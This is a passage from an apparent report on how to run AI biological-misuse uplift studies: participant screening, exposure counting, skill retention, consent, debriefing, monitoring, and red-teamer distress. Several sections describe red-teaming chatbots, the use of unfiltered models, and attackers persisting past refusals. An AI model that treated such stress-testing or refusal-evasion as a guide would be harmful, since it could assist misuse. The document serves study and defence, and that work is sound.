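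These cases cannot show how often credentialed scientists are dangerous, because Anthropic chose them for being notable. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That finding falls far short of justifying suspicion of all biologists in those countries.

Anthropic concluded that it could not reliably identify users' intent in highly technical dual-use work. It still wants providers of advanced biological AI to use account and institutional information to decide whom to trust, and to keep enough data to detect misuse. The two positions are compatible if credentials show that a user has a legitimate need and that someone can answer for them. This reasoning is less persuasive in an uplift study, where a volunteer may have no professional need for the dangerous material.

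### How screening changes the results

Screening for trustworthiness can leave a study with participants who do not resemble the attackers they are meant to represent. Volunteers who pass a background check and sign a confidentiality agreement are probably more law-abiding and cautious than someone planning an attack.

These differences distort the measured uplift only when they change how much the AI helps. If caution lowers performance equally in both arms, the gap between them stays the same. But a cautious volunteer may give up when a model refuses a question, while an attacker may keep trying. A study of cautious people would then underestimate the uplift from a model with safeguards. Using a model that never refuses would mostly remove this problem, but a leak of its answers would be more serious.

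Selecting participants by reputation also favors established experts, who tend to have the longest records of responsible conduct but bring far more prior ability than beginners. Experts may gain little from AI assistance because they already know the answers, or a lot because they know what to ask and can spot mistakes. Either way, researchers cannot safely apply results from experts to novices.

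Researchers could instead look for beginners among people whom an employer already knows, as Romero-Severson and colleagues did at Los Alamos. This approach is useful, although staff at a national laboratory probably have more technical aptitude than most beginners. None of the trials described so far compared screened with unscreened volunteers, so it is not known how much screening distorts the results.

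### Deterrence and later accountability

Screening can also reduce risk by discouraging dangerous people from applying. The National Research Council points out that even an inaccurate polygraph might do this if applicants believe it works. NSABB similarly suggests that the prospect of an FBI check may partly explain why so few people fail it.

The earlier example leaves out deterrence. If half of the ten dangerous people decided not to apply, and the check caught half of the rest, the chance of admitting at least one in a study of 150 would fall to about 0.4 per cent. This figure is invented, like the others, and nobody has measured deterrence in an uplift study. Deterrence would probably work best on people with something to hide from a records search. An agent with a clean record would have less reason to worry. A sincere applicant might also stay away because of an old conviction or a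 dislike of surveillance. People who stay away could still use a public chatbot, but they would miss the training and, in some studies, the unfiltered model.

Researchers can lose some of these benefits by trusting the check too much. The National Research Council repeats a warning from industrial psychologists that employers who introduce an honesty test may drop their other precautions against theft, and that theft may then rise. Researchers running an uplift study would make a similar mistake if they gave volunteers a more dangerous task or less supervision because they had passed the check.

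Verifying volunteers' identities is useful even if the check doesn't predict who will misuse what they learn. If someone later misuses material from a study, investigators can find out who had access to it, and volunteers who know this have a reason to be careful. The select agent system also monitors people after approving them. NSABB found in 2009 that the FBI received automatic notice when an approved person was arrested, and that the FBI had begun comparing approved people's names with terrorism and other databases about every six months.

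A privately run study normally has no such arrangement, so its background check describes a person only up to the day of admission.

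## How much dangerous knowledge participants keep, and how many people to expose

Researchers can't follow participants for years, and they can learn little from a background check about who will later become dangerous. But they can decide how many people see hazardous material and how much each person learns. Supporters of limiting exposure see it as a safeguard that still helps when screening fails.

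### Counting exposure

In 2024, OpenAI tried to keep the total number of people exposed as low as possible "without sacrificing the integrity of the evaluation", because every repeat of its study, by any developer, would expose new people. Nobody appears to count how many people these studies expose in total. If five developers each tested four models a year with 100 new people per model, 2,000 people a year would learn something hazardous, although no company had chosen that number and each study may seem small to the company that runs it.

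The number of participants is only one part of exposure. OpenAI's 100 participants typically worked for about three hours each, or some 310 hours in total. RAND's 45 participants could spend up to 80 hours each, or 3,600 in total, and they wrote whole attack plans rather than answers about unrelated stages. Total hours are also an imperfect measure, since the 153 novices in the Active Site trial had up to about 24,000 hours but worked with low-hazard materials. The most important factor is what the material would allow someone to do. On four of OpenAI's five tasks, very few people scored 9 or 10 out of 10, so few left with a complete answer.

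The number of people exposed includes the control arm, whose members read the same questions and spend hours looking for the answers. A study of 100 people therefore exposes all 100, even if those with the model see more. Staff can also learn from the material. To protect the study's integrity, Zhang and colleagues withheld the correct answers from the researchers who collected data from participants, except for two sets of questions that were already public. This also limited what those researchers learned.

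A study can use fewer people if each participant works both with and without AI. Ten of Zhang and colleagues' participants did this, which removed differences in ability and background from the comparison. But each person then sees much more material. Inviting the same people back to test every new model would also increase their exposure, and they would soon stop being novices.

### Public information and wasted exposure

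Much of the material is already public, which is an argument against keeping studies very small. OpenAI noted that bioterrorism has nevertheless been rare, and concluded that the main obstacle was more likely to be getting access to a laboratory or relevant expertise. If so, exposing another 50 people to the material adds very little danger, especially if they have never worked in a laboratory.

However, some people can find and recognise public information more easily than others. Someone who spends an afternoon on questions written by specialists learns which facts matter and which searches are worthwhile. OpenAI's confidentiality rules covered even material from open sources.

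A small study can also expose people to dangerous knowledge without answering its question, because a small sample makes it more likely to miss a real danger. OpenAI, which had only 25 people in each combination of expertise and study arm, pointed out that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms, while missing a real danger could be much more harmful in this field.

If a study is inconclusive, someone will probably want to repeat it with new people. Two studies of 50 expose as many people as one study of 100, and their results are hard to combine unless they use similar tasks and scoring. Researchers should therefore try to minimise the number of people exposed per question answered, which may require a larger study.

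Researchers can also expose participants to the tasks without learning much about the model. Some people in the AI arm of OpenAI's study never used GPT-4. OpenAI let them choose because a real attacker might also ignore a useful tool. This makes the study more realistic, but it weakens the comparison between arms without reducing the number of people exposed.

### An invented exposure sum

Suppose a study has 100 participants and that 1 person in 10,000 has harmful intent, as in the earlier screening example. Suppose also that such a person has a 0.3 chance of remembering the important material when it is needed, and a 0.1 chance of being unable to get it any other way. The expected number of cases is:

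100 × 1/10,000 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0003

At this rate, about one in 3,300 such studies would give a person with harmful intent useful knowledge they would not otherwise have. Most people in that position would still be far from carrying out an attack.

Researchers know the first number because they choose it. The other three are guesses, and the table shows how much each one matters.

| Change to the assumptions | Expected cases |
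|---|---:|
| No change | 0.0003 |
| 50 participants instead of 100 | 0.00015 |
| Harmful intent in 1 person in 100,000 | 0.00003 |
| Certain to remember the important material | 0.001 |
| A 0.5 chance of being unable to get it elsewhere | 0.0015 |
| Twenty studies of 100 people | 0.006 |

Uncertainty about harmful intent alone could easily affect the estimated risk more than any choice of sample size. Still, halving the sample halves the estimate whatever the other numbers are, so researchers can be confident about the proportional effect of a smaller sample.

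The calculation also uses an average person's chance of remembering the material, even for a dangerous participant. Someone who planned to misuse the material would have a reason to memorise it, write it down that evening and practise, so their chance of remembering it might be close to 1. But a determined attacker might also be more likely to find the same material without the study, which would lower the last factor.

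Severity matters because the sum does not estimate harm. Suppose one case in 100 led to an attack, which would mean three attacks per million studies. Each study would then cause 0.00003 expected deaths if an attack killed ten people, and three if it killed a million. People can therefore agree on every number in the original sum and still disagree about whether to run the study, because they have different attacks in mind.

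A fair comparison must also include the harm the study might prevent. If a model had 10 million users and 1 in 10,000 had harmful intent, 1,000 dangerous people could use it. A study that led the developer to improve its safeguards even slightly could prevent far more than 0.0003 cases. This is a strong argument for running studies, but only if they are large enough to be informative and the developer would act on the results.

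### Precision lost in a smaller study

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of chance. For the difference between two arms of equal size, it is *s* × √(2/*n*), where *s* is the standard deviation of individual scores and *n* is the number of people in each arm. Halving *n* makes the standard error about 41 per cent larger.

If scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, another invented figure, a study with 50 people in each arm has a standard error of 0.40 and a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. With 25 in each arm, the standard error is 0.57 and the margin is about 1.1 points. An observed gain of 0.88, like that of OpenAI's experts, would be distinguishable from zero in the larger study but not in the smaller one. Under the assumptions in the exposure sum, the smaller study would avoid 0.00015 expected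 cases, but it might leave the developer unsure whether the model helped.

The same formula limits the case for very large studies. Halving the standard error takes four times as many participants, and so four times the exposure. Each additional participant adds as much exposure as the last but improves the estimate less.

Studies of rare successes need even more people. Hong and colleagues had 153 participants, very few of whom completed the core sequence, so they had only a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success. They learned more from the same people by recording how far each participant got through the steps of a task. Researchers using hazardous tasks could do the same before deciding to recruit more people. They could also plan to stop early once the answer is clear.

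### How quickly skills fade

Research on memory and skill gives some guidance on the 0.3 in the exposure sum, although none of it comes from uplift studies. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 data points from 53 articles and found substantial loss when people did not practise. A larger meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement. Without practice, people lost half their gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gain in speed after about 13 months.

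How much of the accuracy gain people keep after a year depends on the shape of the forgetting curve. About 28 per cent would be left if they lost the same proportion of their remaining gain each month, but only about 8 per cent if they lost the same amount each month. The invented figure of 0.3 is therefore plausible for the accuracy of an average person's hand skills, but it could be several times too high.

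It could also be much too low. Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026), in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, retested 25 medical students who had spent eight hours over four weeks learning to stitch under magnification. A year later, they had kept an estimated 76 per cent of their improvement in speed and 68 per cent of their reduction in errors, although the second estimate was very imprecise. When they tried again after a break of about five minutes, they recovered their earlier speed, and the quality of their work improved but did not fully recover.

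The concern that people can quickly recover lost skills outweighs the reassurance that skills decay. Retention studies usually measure performance after a long break, but someone planning an attack could practise first, so a skill that seems partly lost after a year might return in an afternoon.

Schildt and colleagues also found that students who had learned only from videos slowed down more over the year than those with a tutor. Uplift participants often have no teacher, so they might also retain less of what they learn. But the groups were small, and everyone who failed to return came from the video group.

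People can keep one part of what they learn and lose another, as studies of resuscitation training show. *Skill retention after school-based CPR training* (Onbasilar, von Groote and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 studies of schoolchildren. The quality of their chest compressions was markedly lower six to eight months after training, but in the randomised trials the share who remembered to call an ambulance fell only from 78 to 75 per cent over the same period. People may remember a simple instruction much longer than a movement that needs practice. If the most dangerous thing participants learn in an uplift study is a single fact, they may still remember it months later.

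Strict tests can make forgetting look more complete than it is. *Retention of first aid and basic life support skills* (de Ruijter, Biersteker and colleagues, 2014) reports that only 2 per cent of 94 medical students passed both the first aid and the life support parts of a test a year after a compulsory course. Those who failed had not necessarily forgotten everything, and someone who remembered half of a dangerous procedure could look up the rest.

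The schedule also affects how much people retain. Lee (2026), in *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, reviewed 20 studies and found that people generally retained more from several spaced sessions than from one. An uplift study spread over eight weeks may therefore leave participants with more lasting skill than a single-session study with the same total hours.

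There is less evidence about tasks like written planning. *Using a flipped classroom teaching and learning approach to promote scientific literacy* reports that students' scientific literacy skills had returned to their starting level four months after a research methods course. That is mildly reassuring, but people may remember an attack-planning exercise better because it is much stranger than a methods course.

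All these estimates are rough. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine*, a review, found that 81 per cent of the studies it covered measured retention mainly to judge a teaching method rather than to measure forgetting. The follow-up periods were also short and varied.

### What people remember after learning with AI

People who get answers from AI may learn less from a task than people who have to work them out. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. An ordinary chat version of GPT-4 raised grades in practice sessions by 48 per cent, but once they lost access, those students did 17 per cent worse than students who had never had it. A tutoring version designed to protect learning raised practice grades by 127 per cent and largely avoided the later harm.

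Several newer experiments have found similar effects. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, let online volunteers use GPT-5 for fraction problems and then removed it without warning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Anthropic's summary of that study gives the average quiz scores. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested what 55 computer science students remembered about programming tasks, right after the tasks and again two days later. In the trial with the longest delay, *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui gave business students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a topic.

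| Experiment | Test taken without AI | Learned with AI | Learned without AI |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Liu and colleagues, first experiment | Fractions, immediately | 57% | 74% |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Fractions, immediately | 71% | 77% |
| Shen and Tamkin | Quiz on the programming library | 50% | 67% |
| Bergh and colleagues | Recall, immediately | 41% | 53% |
| Bergh and colleagues | Recall, 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |
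| Barcaui | Surprise test, 45 days later | 57.5% | 68.5% |

Liu and colleagues' second result is more reliable than their first. Their first experiment excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, which probably removed more weak participants from the control group than from the group with AI help. In the second experiment, they chose whom to exclude before anyone had AI, and the gap between the groups was smaller.

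AI seems mainly to reduce how much people learn in the first place. Bergh and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the two groups forgot over 48 hours, although two days is too short to show what happens over months. They also cite an earlier study of beginner programmers in which AI made no significant difference to retention immediately or a week later.

How much people retain probably depends on how they use AI. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the 61 per cent of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the control group. The participants chose how to use the model, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*,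 followed students for seven weeks and found that lasting learning depended on how their later practice with AI was organised. Someone who wanted to retain a dangerous skill could likewise ask for explanations and keep practising.

Some evidence also comes from ordinary study. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, students did worse in supervised tests on the kinds of problem that AI could solve. This was a comparison across years rather than a randomised experiment, so other changes may have contributed.

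These findings suggest that participants in an uplift study may produce a better plan with AI but remember less of it. Bergh and colleagues' students scored 89 per cent on their programming tasks with AI, compared with 69 per cent without it, but recalled less afterwards. The AI arm's written answers could therefore be more dangerous than what its members remember. Members of the control arm may produce worse answers but remember more of the work behind them, which is another reason to count them among the people exposed.

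AI assistance is not a reliable safeguard, however. All these experiments tested people without AI, whereas a future attacker would probably have some model available and might only need to remember what to ask. Poor unaided memory is more reassuring if the study used an unfiltered model that participants cannot use again, but even then they could ask another model the same questions.

### Whether anyone has retested participants

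No published uplift study appears to have tested its participants months later. Hong and colleagues were unusually well placed to do so because they knew who had learned to grow cells, with AI and without it. Retesting those people after six months and a year would show how much of an ordinary laboratory skill lasts and whether AI makes a difference. Schildt and colleagues persuaded 25 of their 30 original students to return after a year, so such a follow-up is feasible.

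A retest can also refresh the skill it measures, as the surgical students' second attempt showed. This would matter little if the skill were growing harmless cells, but researchers should not ask people to recall a dangerous procedure just to find out how much they have forgotten. They could instead include some harmless facts of similar difficulty in the original material and test only those later. The results would give a better estimate than 0.3 for an ordinary volunteer, though probably still not for someone who had set out to remember.

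### Two kinds of debriefing

Debriefing after deception research is meant to correct false beliefs. Psychologists who falsely tell volunteers that they failed a test, for example, should explain the deception at the end and make sure that nobody leaves feeling incompetent. This does not always work, since some people go on believing the feedback after learning that it was invented.

In security work, a debriefing mainly reminds people of their continuing duties. When US officials lose access to classified information, for example, a security officer tells them that they must still protect it and usually asks them to sign an acknowledgement. The purpose is to stop them from disclosing what they know, since nobody expects them to forget it.

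An uplift study may need both kinds of debriefing, but neither can remove true knowledge. A researcher can correct a false belief but has nothing to replace a correct answer with, and telling participants to forget it may only remind them of it. Debriefing therefore leaves the chance of remembering in the exposure sum unchanged. It might discourage someone who was undecided about misusing the material, but it will do more to prevent careless disclosure, which the sum does not include.

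The two kinds of debriefing can also conflict. Participants normally have a good claim to know when a study has misled them, and AI models make mistakes. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the models frequently recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. If a model gives bad safety advice, staff should correct it, because someone could get hurt. But if a participant's attack plan fails because of one wrong step, correcting that step would make the plan more dangerous. Staff can tell everyone that the models' answers contained errors without saying which ones.

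Scores raise a similar problem, because someone who learns that a plan scored 9 out of 10 knows it is nearly complete. Liu and colleagues showed their volunteers the correct solution after each wrong answer so that they could learn from it. Researchers running a hazardous study should avoid this because it teaches participants, and should also withhold graders' comments and individual marks from them.

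#### What a useful debriefing contains

In a good debriefing, staff first explain the study's general purpose and anything they withheld earlier that is now safe to reveal. They then tell participants whether they may mention the study on a CV, what they can tell a partner or doctor, and how long any restrictions last. A vague instruction to be careful is hard to follow when a friend asks a direct question, so staff might suggest an answer, such as "I helped to test an AI system, but I can't discuss the tasks."

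Staff should also collect notes and borrowed devices, close accounts, and ask whether participants have saved anything elsewhere. Participants need the name of someone to contact if the work continues to trouble them, a stranger asks about it, or they become worried about another participant. People who leave early need the same information, since they may already have seen hazardous material.

OpenAI covered confidentiality in training before participants saw the tasks. This order lets people who dislike the restrictions leave before they have learned anything. A closing session can then be a short reminder, and it gives staff their first chance to answer questions that arose during the work.

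#### Whether to name the dangerous parts

If staff list the most dangerous things participants saw, this may help participants obey the rules, but it also shows them what is worth remembering. A novice may have read 40 facts without knowing which three matter. Discussing those three would probably also help the novice remember them, since recalling information is a well-established way to retain it.

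If staff say nothing specific, however, a participant could reveal something important without realising it. The safest solution is usually to apply one rule to all the tasks, answers and conversations with the model, without ranking them. Participants who are unsure about a detail can ask staff privately.

Experts are a partial exception because they will probably recognise the sensitive parts anyway. Naming those parts to a virologist, for example, reveals less and may prevent a misunderstanding. But even an expert may not know that a model has solved a problem that specialists still find difficult, and staff should not point that out unnecessarily. No experiment seems to have compared specific and general security debriefings, so this advice relies on judgement and on what psychologists know about memory.

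### Testing the model without participants

Researchers can avoid exposing any participants by giving the tasks directly to the model. This is usually enough when they only want to know whether the model can supply a piece of information. If the model writes a correct and usable answer by itself, a person could copy it, so testing 100 volunteers would add little.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so a developer who relied on a model's own score would usually have overestimated what a novice could achieve with it. Overestimating is the safer mistake for security, but it may lead the developer to restrict legitimate users unnecessarily.

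The same argument may not apply to experts, who can ask better questions, notice errors and combine the model's answers with their own knowledge. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, because the experts in their comparison had no access to AI. A model that fails on its own might still give a good virologist the one piece of information they lack. Before recruiting outside experts, a developer could ask a few of its own specialists, who already know the material, to work with the model. This could reveal a serious danger without exposing many new people, though it would not measure uplift precisely.

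Model-only tests are least useful for physical work. Hong and colleagues found that models' strong scores on written tests did not carry over to the laboratory. They suggest this is because specialists write benchmark questions in technical language, while beginners may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Researchers still need human participants to find out whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory, but they can generally give them harmless tasks.

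This leaves fairly few reasons to recruit volunteers for hazardous written tasks. It makes sense to test the model first and recruit people only if the result is unclear and a human study could change a decision about release or safeguards. If the developer would add the same safeguards whatever the study found, it has no good reason to expose anyone. If it does need a human study, it should work out beforehand how many participants it needs to get a useful answer, and not recruit fewer.

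Replacing participants doesn't remove all exposure, because someone may still have to read and grade the model's answers. OpenAI used an automated grader as a third check after two human experts. If automated grading proves accurate enough, a few specialists could review only a sample of the answers.

AI agents could also simulate novice users, but they would have to make realistic mistakes. An agent that knows the right technical terms will ask better questions than most beginners. Researchers could compare the agents' conversations with those Hong and colleagues recorded from real novices, and replace people with agents only where both sets of conversations led to similar results.

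## What participants must be told and protected from

Researchers who need volunteers have to explain what the work involves, which is difficult when the task is to plan an attack. An advertisement offering students an unfiltered AI model and a week of weapons planning might attract people who want to cause harm. Volunteers who know that the researchers are looking for danger may hold back, or try harder than they otherwise would. If the consent form names the pathogen and the most difficult step, even people who decline will have learned something hazardous. But a form that mentions only "AI and biology" doesn't give people enough information to decide whether to take part.

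The consent rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) require researchers to give people the information a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to participate, and a chance to discuss it. The form must open with a short account of the main reasons for and against taking part, and must explain the study's purposes, procedures and length, and any foreseeable risks to the participant. A reasonable person would surely want to know that the work involves planning mass killing, even if only on paper, and that they will have to keep it secret afterward, but the name of the pathogen would rarely change anyone's decision.

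Secrecy can also keep recruits from getting advice about the study. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Informed Consent FAQs*, guidance written for an earlier version of the Common Rule, suggests that boards consider whether recruits may feel discouraged from seeking advice. A recruit who has already promised not to talk about the study cannot ask a parent or a lawyer about it. Researchers could give recruits a one-page summary that is safe to show to anyone.

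### How much to reveal, and when

Researchers can reveal the study in stages. The nonprofit in the earlier example could advertise paid work on AI and laboratory skills, and mention that some of the material is disturbing and confidential. Applicants who pass the first checks would learn at an interview that the last week involves planning a simulated attack. Only those who agree to this would see the questions, and they could still leave before answering any.

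HHS describes consent as a process that begins with the advertisement and continues until the study ends, so staged disclosure fits the rules if people agree to each stage before it happens. A board can also let researchers question applicants or check records to determine eligibility before obtaining full consent, although other laws may require permission for a background check. The main drawback of staged disclosure is that people who have already given up two afternoons may feel obliged to continue. Paying them for the interview whether or not they continue would help.

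Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) followed a similar sequence in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. The study's 20 participants, students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, tried to make chatbots produce prejudiced remarks about people like themselves. The advertisement warned of offensive content on that subject, and applicants agreed to it before enrolling. At the session, the researchers explained the consent form aloud and continued only with those who agreed again.

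Another option is authorised concealment, in which people agree in advance that they will not know everything. The exemption for benign behavioural interventions in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires the participant's prior agreement. William & Mary's guidance for researchers, *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception*, quotes the further condition that, if a study uses deception, participants must agree beforehand to being misled about its nature or purpose, or left unaware of it. UCSB (the University of California, Santa Barbara) reproduces an example from SACHRP in which customers surveyed about tipping are told that the researchers will reveal some aspects of the study only at the end.

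In its *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), SACHRP explains that the exemption for these interventions is for research in which board review would probably add little protection, which is hard to say of a misuse study. Brigham Young University's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* makes the lead researcher responsible for justifying any deception and showing that the alternatives are inadequate. Researchers running a misuse study could probably justify concealing which organism the questions concern or how the two arms differ, but they would struggle to justify concealing that the questions are about weapons.

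If a study does not qualify for the exemption, a board can still approve a consent form that omits some of the usual elements. The Code of Federal Regulations allows this only when the risk to participants is minimal, the study would not be practicable without the omission, and the omission will not harm participants' rights and welfare. Whenever appropriate, the researchers must give participants the missing information afterwards. The nonprofit's written week might pass this test, since it covers only risk to subjects. But a board that approves such an omission cannot waive the reasonable-person standard, which is the better safeguard here.

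The simplest option is a general warning. For its AI safety dataset, *SURE* (2026) had a contractor tell its workers that the data might contain harmful content and that the purpose was to make AI safer. This warning reveals nothing hazardous, but "harmful content" could mean anything from swearing to child abuse. Kim and colleagues' warning was better because it named the kind of content without reproducing it. An uplift study could do the same by telling participants that they will plan a simulated biological attack.

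Harmless studies raise a milder version of the problem. A student who spends eight weeks growing cells may reasonably want to know that the tasks together resemble producing a virus, because some people would object to helping with such research. Hong and colleagues describe the consent process but do not say how much recruits learned about the study's biosecurity purpose.

### Pressure to take part

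HHS distinguishes coercion, which involves an open or implied threat, from undue influence, which often involves an excessive or inappropriate reward. Influence can also be subtle, as when students join a study because everyone else in the class has. In the three uplift studies that describe their recruitment most fully, participants might have found it hard to refuse, for reasons that differed by study.

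Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos employees. A board would ask who invited them, whether their managers learned who had refused, and whether the sessions took place during paid working time. It would also ask what happened to the results, because few employees want a record of failing at a simple laboratory task, particularly at an institution that does security work. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the participants volunteers and report written consent and approval by the laboratory's own board. Their account of recruitment does not mention pay or the role of managers. The laboratory's board had the advantage of knowing the workplace, but an outside board might have found it easier to question how the laboratory treated its staff.

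At Scale AI, most of the people who did the written tasks were in-person hourly staff. Zhang and colleagues paid $28 an hour for this work and $50 an hour for coding, with no bonus for good answers. The flat hourly rate gave people little reason to cheat, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and they had no bonus to lose by stopping. But hourly workers who turn down a task may lose the hours, or fear that they will. HHS gives the example of students who can earn extra credit by taking part in research, and considers the pressure acceptable if they can earn the same credit in another way. A board could likewise ask whether Scale AI offered other work at the same rate to staff who disliked the subject. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this in their sections on ethics and pay.

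Active Site paid by the hour and added a bonus for completing the protocol. HHS recommends paying people as a long study proceeds, because waiting until the end may make them reluctant to leave. The hourly wage follows that advice, but the bonus could undermine it, depending on its size, which Hong and colleagues do not give. If the wage were $20 an hour, a student halfway through would have earned $1,560. Losing a $200 bonus would only mildly discourage that student from leaving, but a $3,000 bonus would be nearly twice what the student had earned so far.

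The board would also want to know what counts as completion. If the bonus depends on attendance, it mainly encourages participants to stay. If it depends on success, it may also tempt beginners to rush or take risks at the bench. HHS says the consent process should cover the terms for partial payment, including what happens if the researchers remove someone. That clause matters more in a misuse study than in most, because staff may have to send a participant home for security reasons before they are sure anything is wrong.

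### Monitoring and who sees the records

Hong and colleagues also monitored participants' searches and conversations with the models. They issued laptops and phones for this purpose, and participants could use the study's tools only during sessions. This protected privacy better than installing monitoring software on participants' own devices would have. The ban on messaging incidentally kept private messages out of the logs.

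Each participant had a secret four-letter code for data collection and a pseudonym, such as "Wise Wolf", for daily use. An independent statistician assigned people to the two arms, and two coordinators who knew the assignments collected the samples. These measures were mainly meant to keep the people who judged the samples from knowing who had used AI, but such codes also protect privacy if staff keep the list of names separately. Someone still has to hold that list so that staff can pay participants and record their consent.

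A log can identify a participant even when a code replaces their name, because they may mention a home town to the chatbot or upload a photograph that shows a face. Published descriptions can identify people too. Zhang and colleagues told participants to keep personal details out of their notes, but their appendix lists the educational background of each of the ten people who did the written tasks. At least one entry is unusual enough that a former classmate could recognise the person. Broad categories, such as "arts degree", would have shown equally well that these people were novices.

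The Code of Federal Regulations requires the consent form to describe how far the researchers will keep identifying records confidential. In a monitored study, those who might see these records can include the coordinators, data analysts, security staff, the ethics board, the monitoring software supplier and the AI companies that run the models. Hong and colleagues name the systems in which they stored data, including Google Drive for laboratory notebooks, but do not say in their account of data collection who could open the computer logs. If participants are employees, the form should state whether anyone in their management can open the logs.

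Courts and police may also want the records. In the United States, a certificate of confidentiality generally bars researchers from giving identifiable, sensitive data to anyone outside the research, even under subpoena, unless the participant consents or another exception applies. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) automatically provides certificates for eligible research it funds, and researchers with other funding can apply for one if their study concerns health.

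A privately funded trial of biology novices might qualify for a certificate, since its results bear on public health. A company's test of whether its model helps attackers is less likely to qualify, and NIH could refuse. A certificate would be most useful for the written study, whose logs look most incriminating. It would not prevent a leak or override laws that require researchers to report certain things, such as some infectious diseases. Hong and colleagues do not mention a certificate in their account of consent and data collection.

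### When a participant reveals harmful intent

A certificate of confidentiality could prevent researchers from calling the police when a participant seems to be planning a real attack. The exceptions mostly depend on a law that requires the disclosure or on the participant's consent. The safest way to get that consent is to ask for it in the consent form, before anyone has said anything alarming.

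Researchers cannot assume they have a legal duty to report, because American law does not generally oblige private citizens to report a crime that someone else may be planning. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case about a psychotherapist whose patient had threatened to kill a particular woman. States differ in how far they follow it, and it may not apply to an uplift study, where staff are not usually the participants' therapists and a would-be attacker may not name a victim. British law is stricter. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to withhold, without a reasonable excuse, information that might help to prevent an act of terrorism.

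Even without a certificate, researchers need to state the limit on confidentiality, because a form that promises complete secrecy would be false if staff intend to report threats. A suitable clause might read: "If we believe that you may seriously harm someone, we may tell the police or others who can prevent it." This will make some participants more guarded, which may slightly distort the study, but honesty justifies that. The clause may also deter someone with bad intentions.

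Staff then have to distinguish a real threat from work on the assignment, which may itself call for alarming questions. More worrying signs include naming a real target that is not in the scenario, trying to take notes home, asking other participants about supplies, or saying they themselves want to carry out the plan. Since very few volunteers are dangerous, most alarms will be false, and a mistaken report to the FBI could do lasting harm to an innocent student.

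Before the study starts, the researchers should name two or three people to judge cases in which a participant may be dangerous, preferably including someone trained in threat assessment who does not work on the study. If a participant worries the staff, they should end the session calmly, close the person's access to the model and preserve the log unaltered. They should not interrogate the person. If the danger seems immediate, they should call the police at once and inform the ethics board afterwards. Otherwise, the named group can meet the same day and decide whether to report the matter, speak to the participant or do nothing. Any report should contain only what the authorities need, and the researchers should not tell the participant's employer or university merely because they feel uneasy.

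The Code of Federal Regulations lets a review board require the consent form to list the circumstances in which researchers may remove a participant without the participant's agreement. With such a clause, staff can remove someone without having to prove that they are dangerous.

### Distress

Beyond the findings on frustration, there is little direct evidence about how participants experience misuse uplift studies. The closest evidence comes from people who red-team AI models by posing as malicious users.

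Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, collect reports of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress among red-teamers. They argue that red-teamers are under particular strain because they help create the disturbing material, whereas content moderators mostly look at what others have made. One study they cite found that people felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job. This is worrying for uplift studies, which measure how well people do.

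Participants can feel stress even when they know that nobody is being hurt. Pendse and colleagues describe a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants who gave electric shocks to a simulated woman showed signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker, but still measurable, when participants communicated with her only by text.

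However, *When Testing AI Tests Us* is a position paper with no new data, so it cannot show how common these problems are. It also notes that red-teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their work. Much of the material it describes involves sexual abuse, racism or graphic violence. Questions about growing a pathogen are drier, and some participants may find them no more upsetting than exam questions.

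Kim and colleagues measured distress with psychological questionnaires before and after participants spent 45 minutes red-teaming. Distress and negative feelings both rose by amounts that are large by the usual statistical standards. Five of the 20 participants had reactions serious enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support, including a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that the future might turn out badly. Individual self-esteem did not change significantly, and 14 participants said the session was too short. Some felt that they were protecting other people. Participants can evidently be upset by a task and still want to continue, so staff should not treat willingness to continue as proof that someone is fine.

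The study was small and had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the content from the effect of doing any demanding task. Its participants also heard insults about their own background, which most people planning an imaginary attack would not. It still shows that people can become distressed in under an hour despite clear warnings and careful preparation.

Kim and colleagues' precautions are easy to copy. They screened applicants with a questionnaire on trauma symptoms, excluded seven, and gave those seven information about counselling. Researchers with training in counselling watched for distress. Anyone could stop early with full pay, and one person stopped ten minutes early. Afterwards, participants had a short guided meditation and a debriefing, and they had contact details for free counselling for a week. No one reported lasting distress. An uplift study that lasts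 eight weeks would need to offer support for longer.

Researchers who use such a questionnaire should keep the answers away from the people who conduct security screening. Applicants who admit to nightmares help the researchers protect them, and they will be less candid if they think the answer makes them look dangerous.

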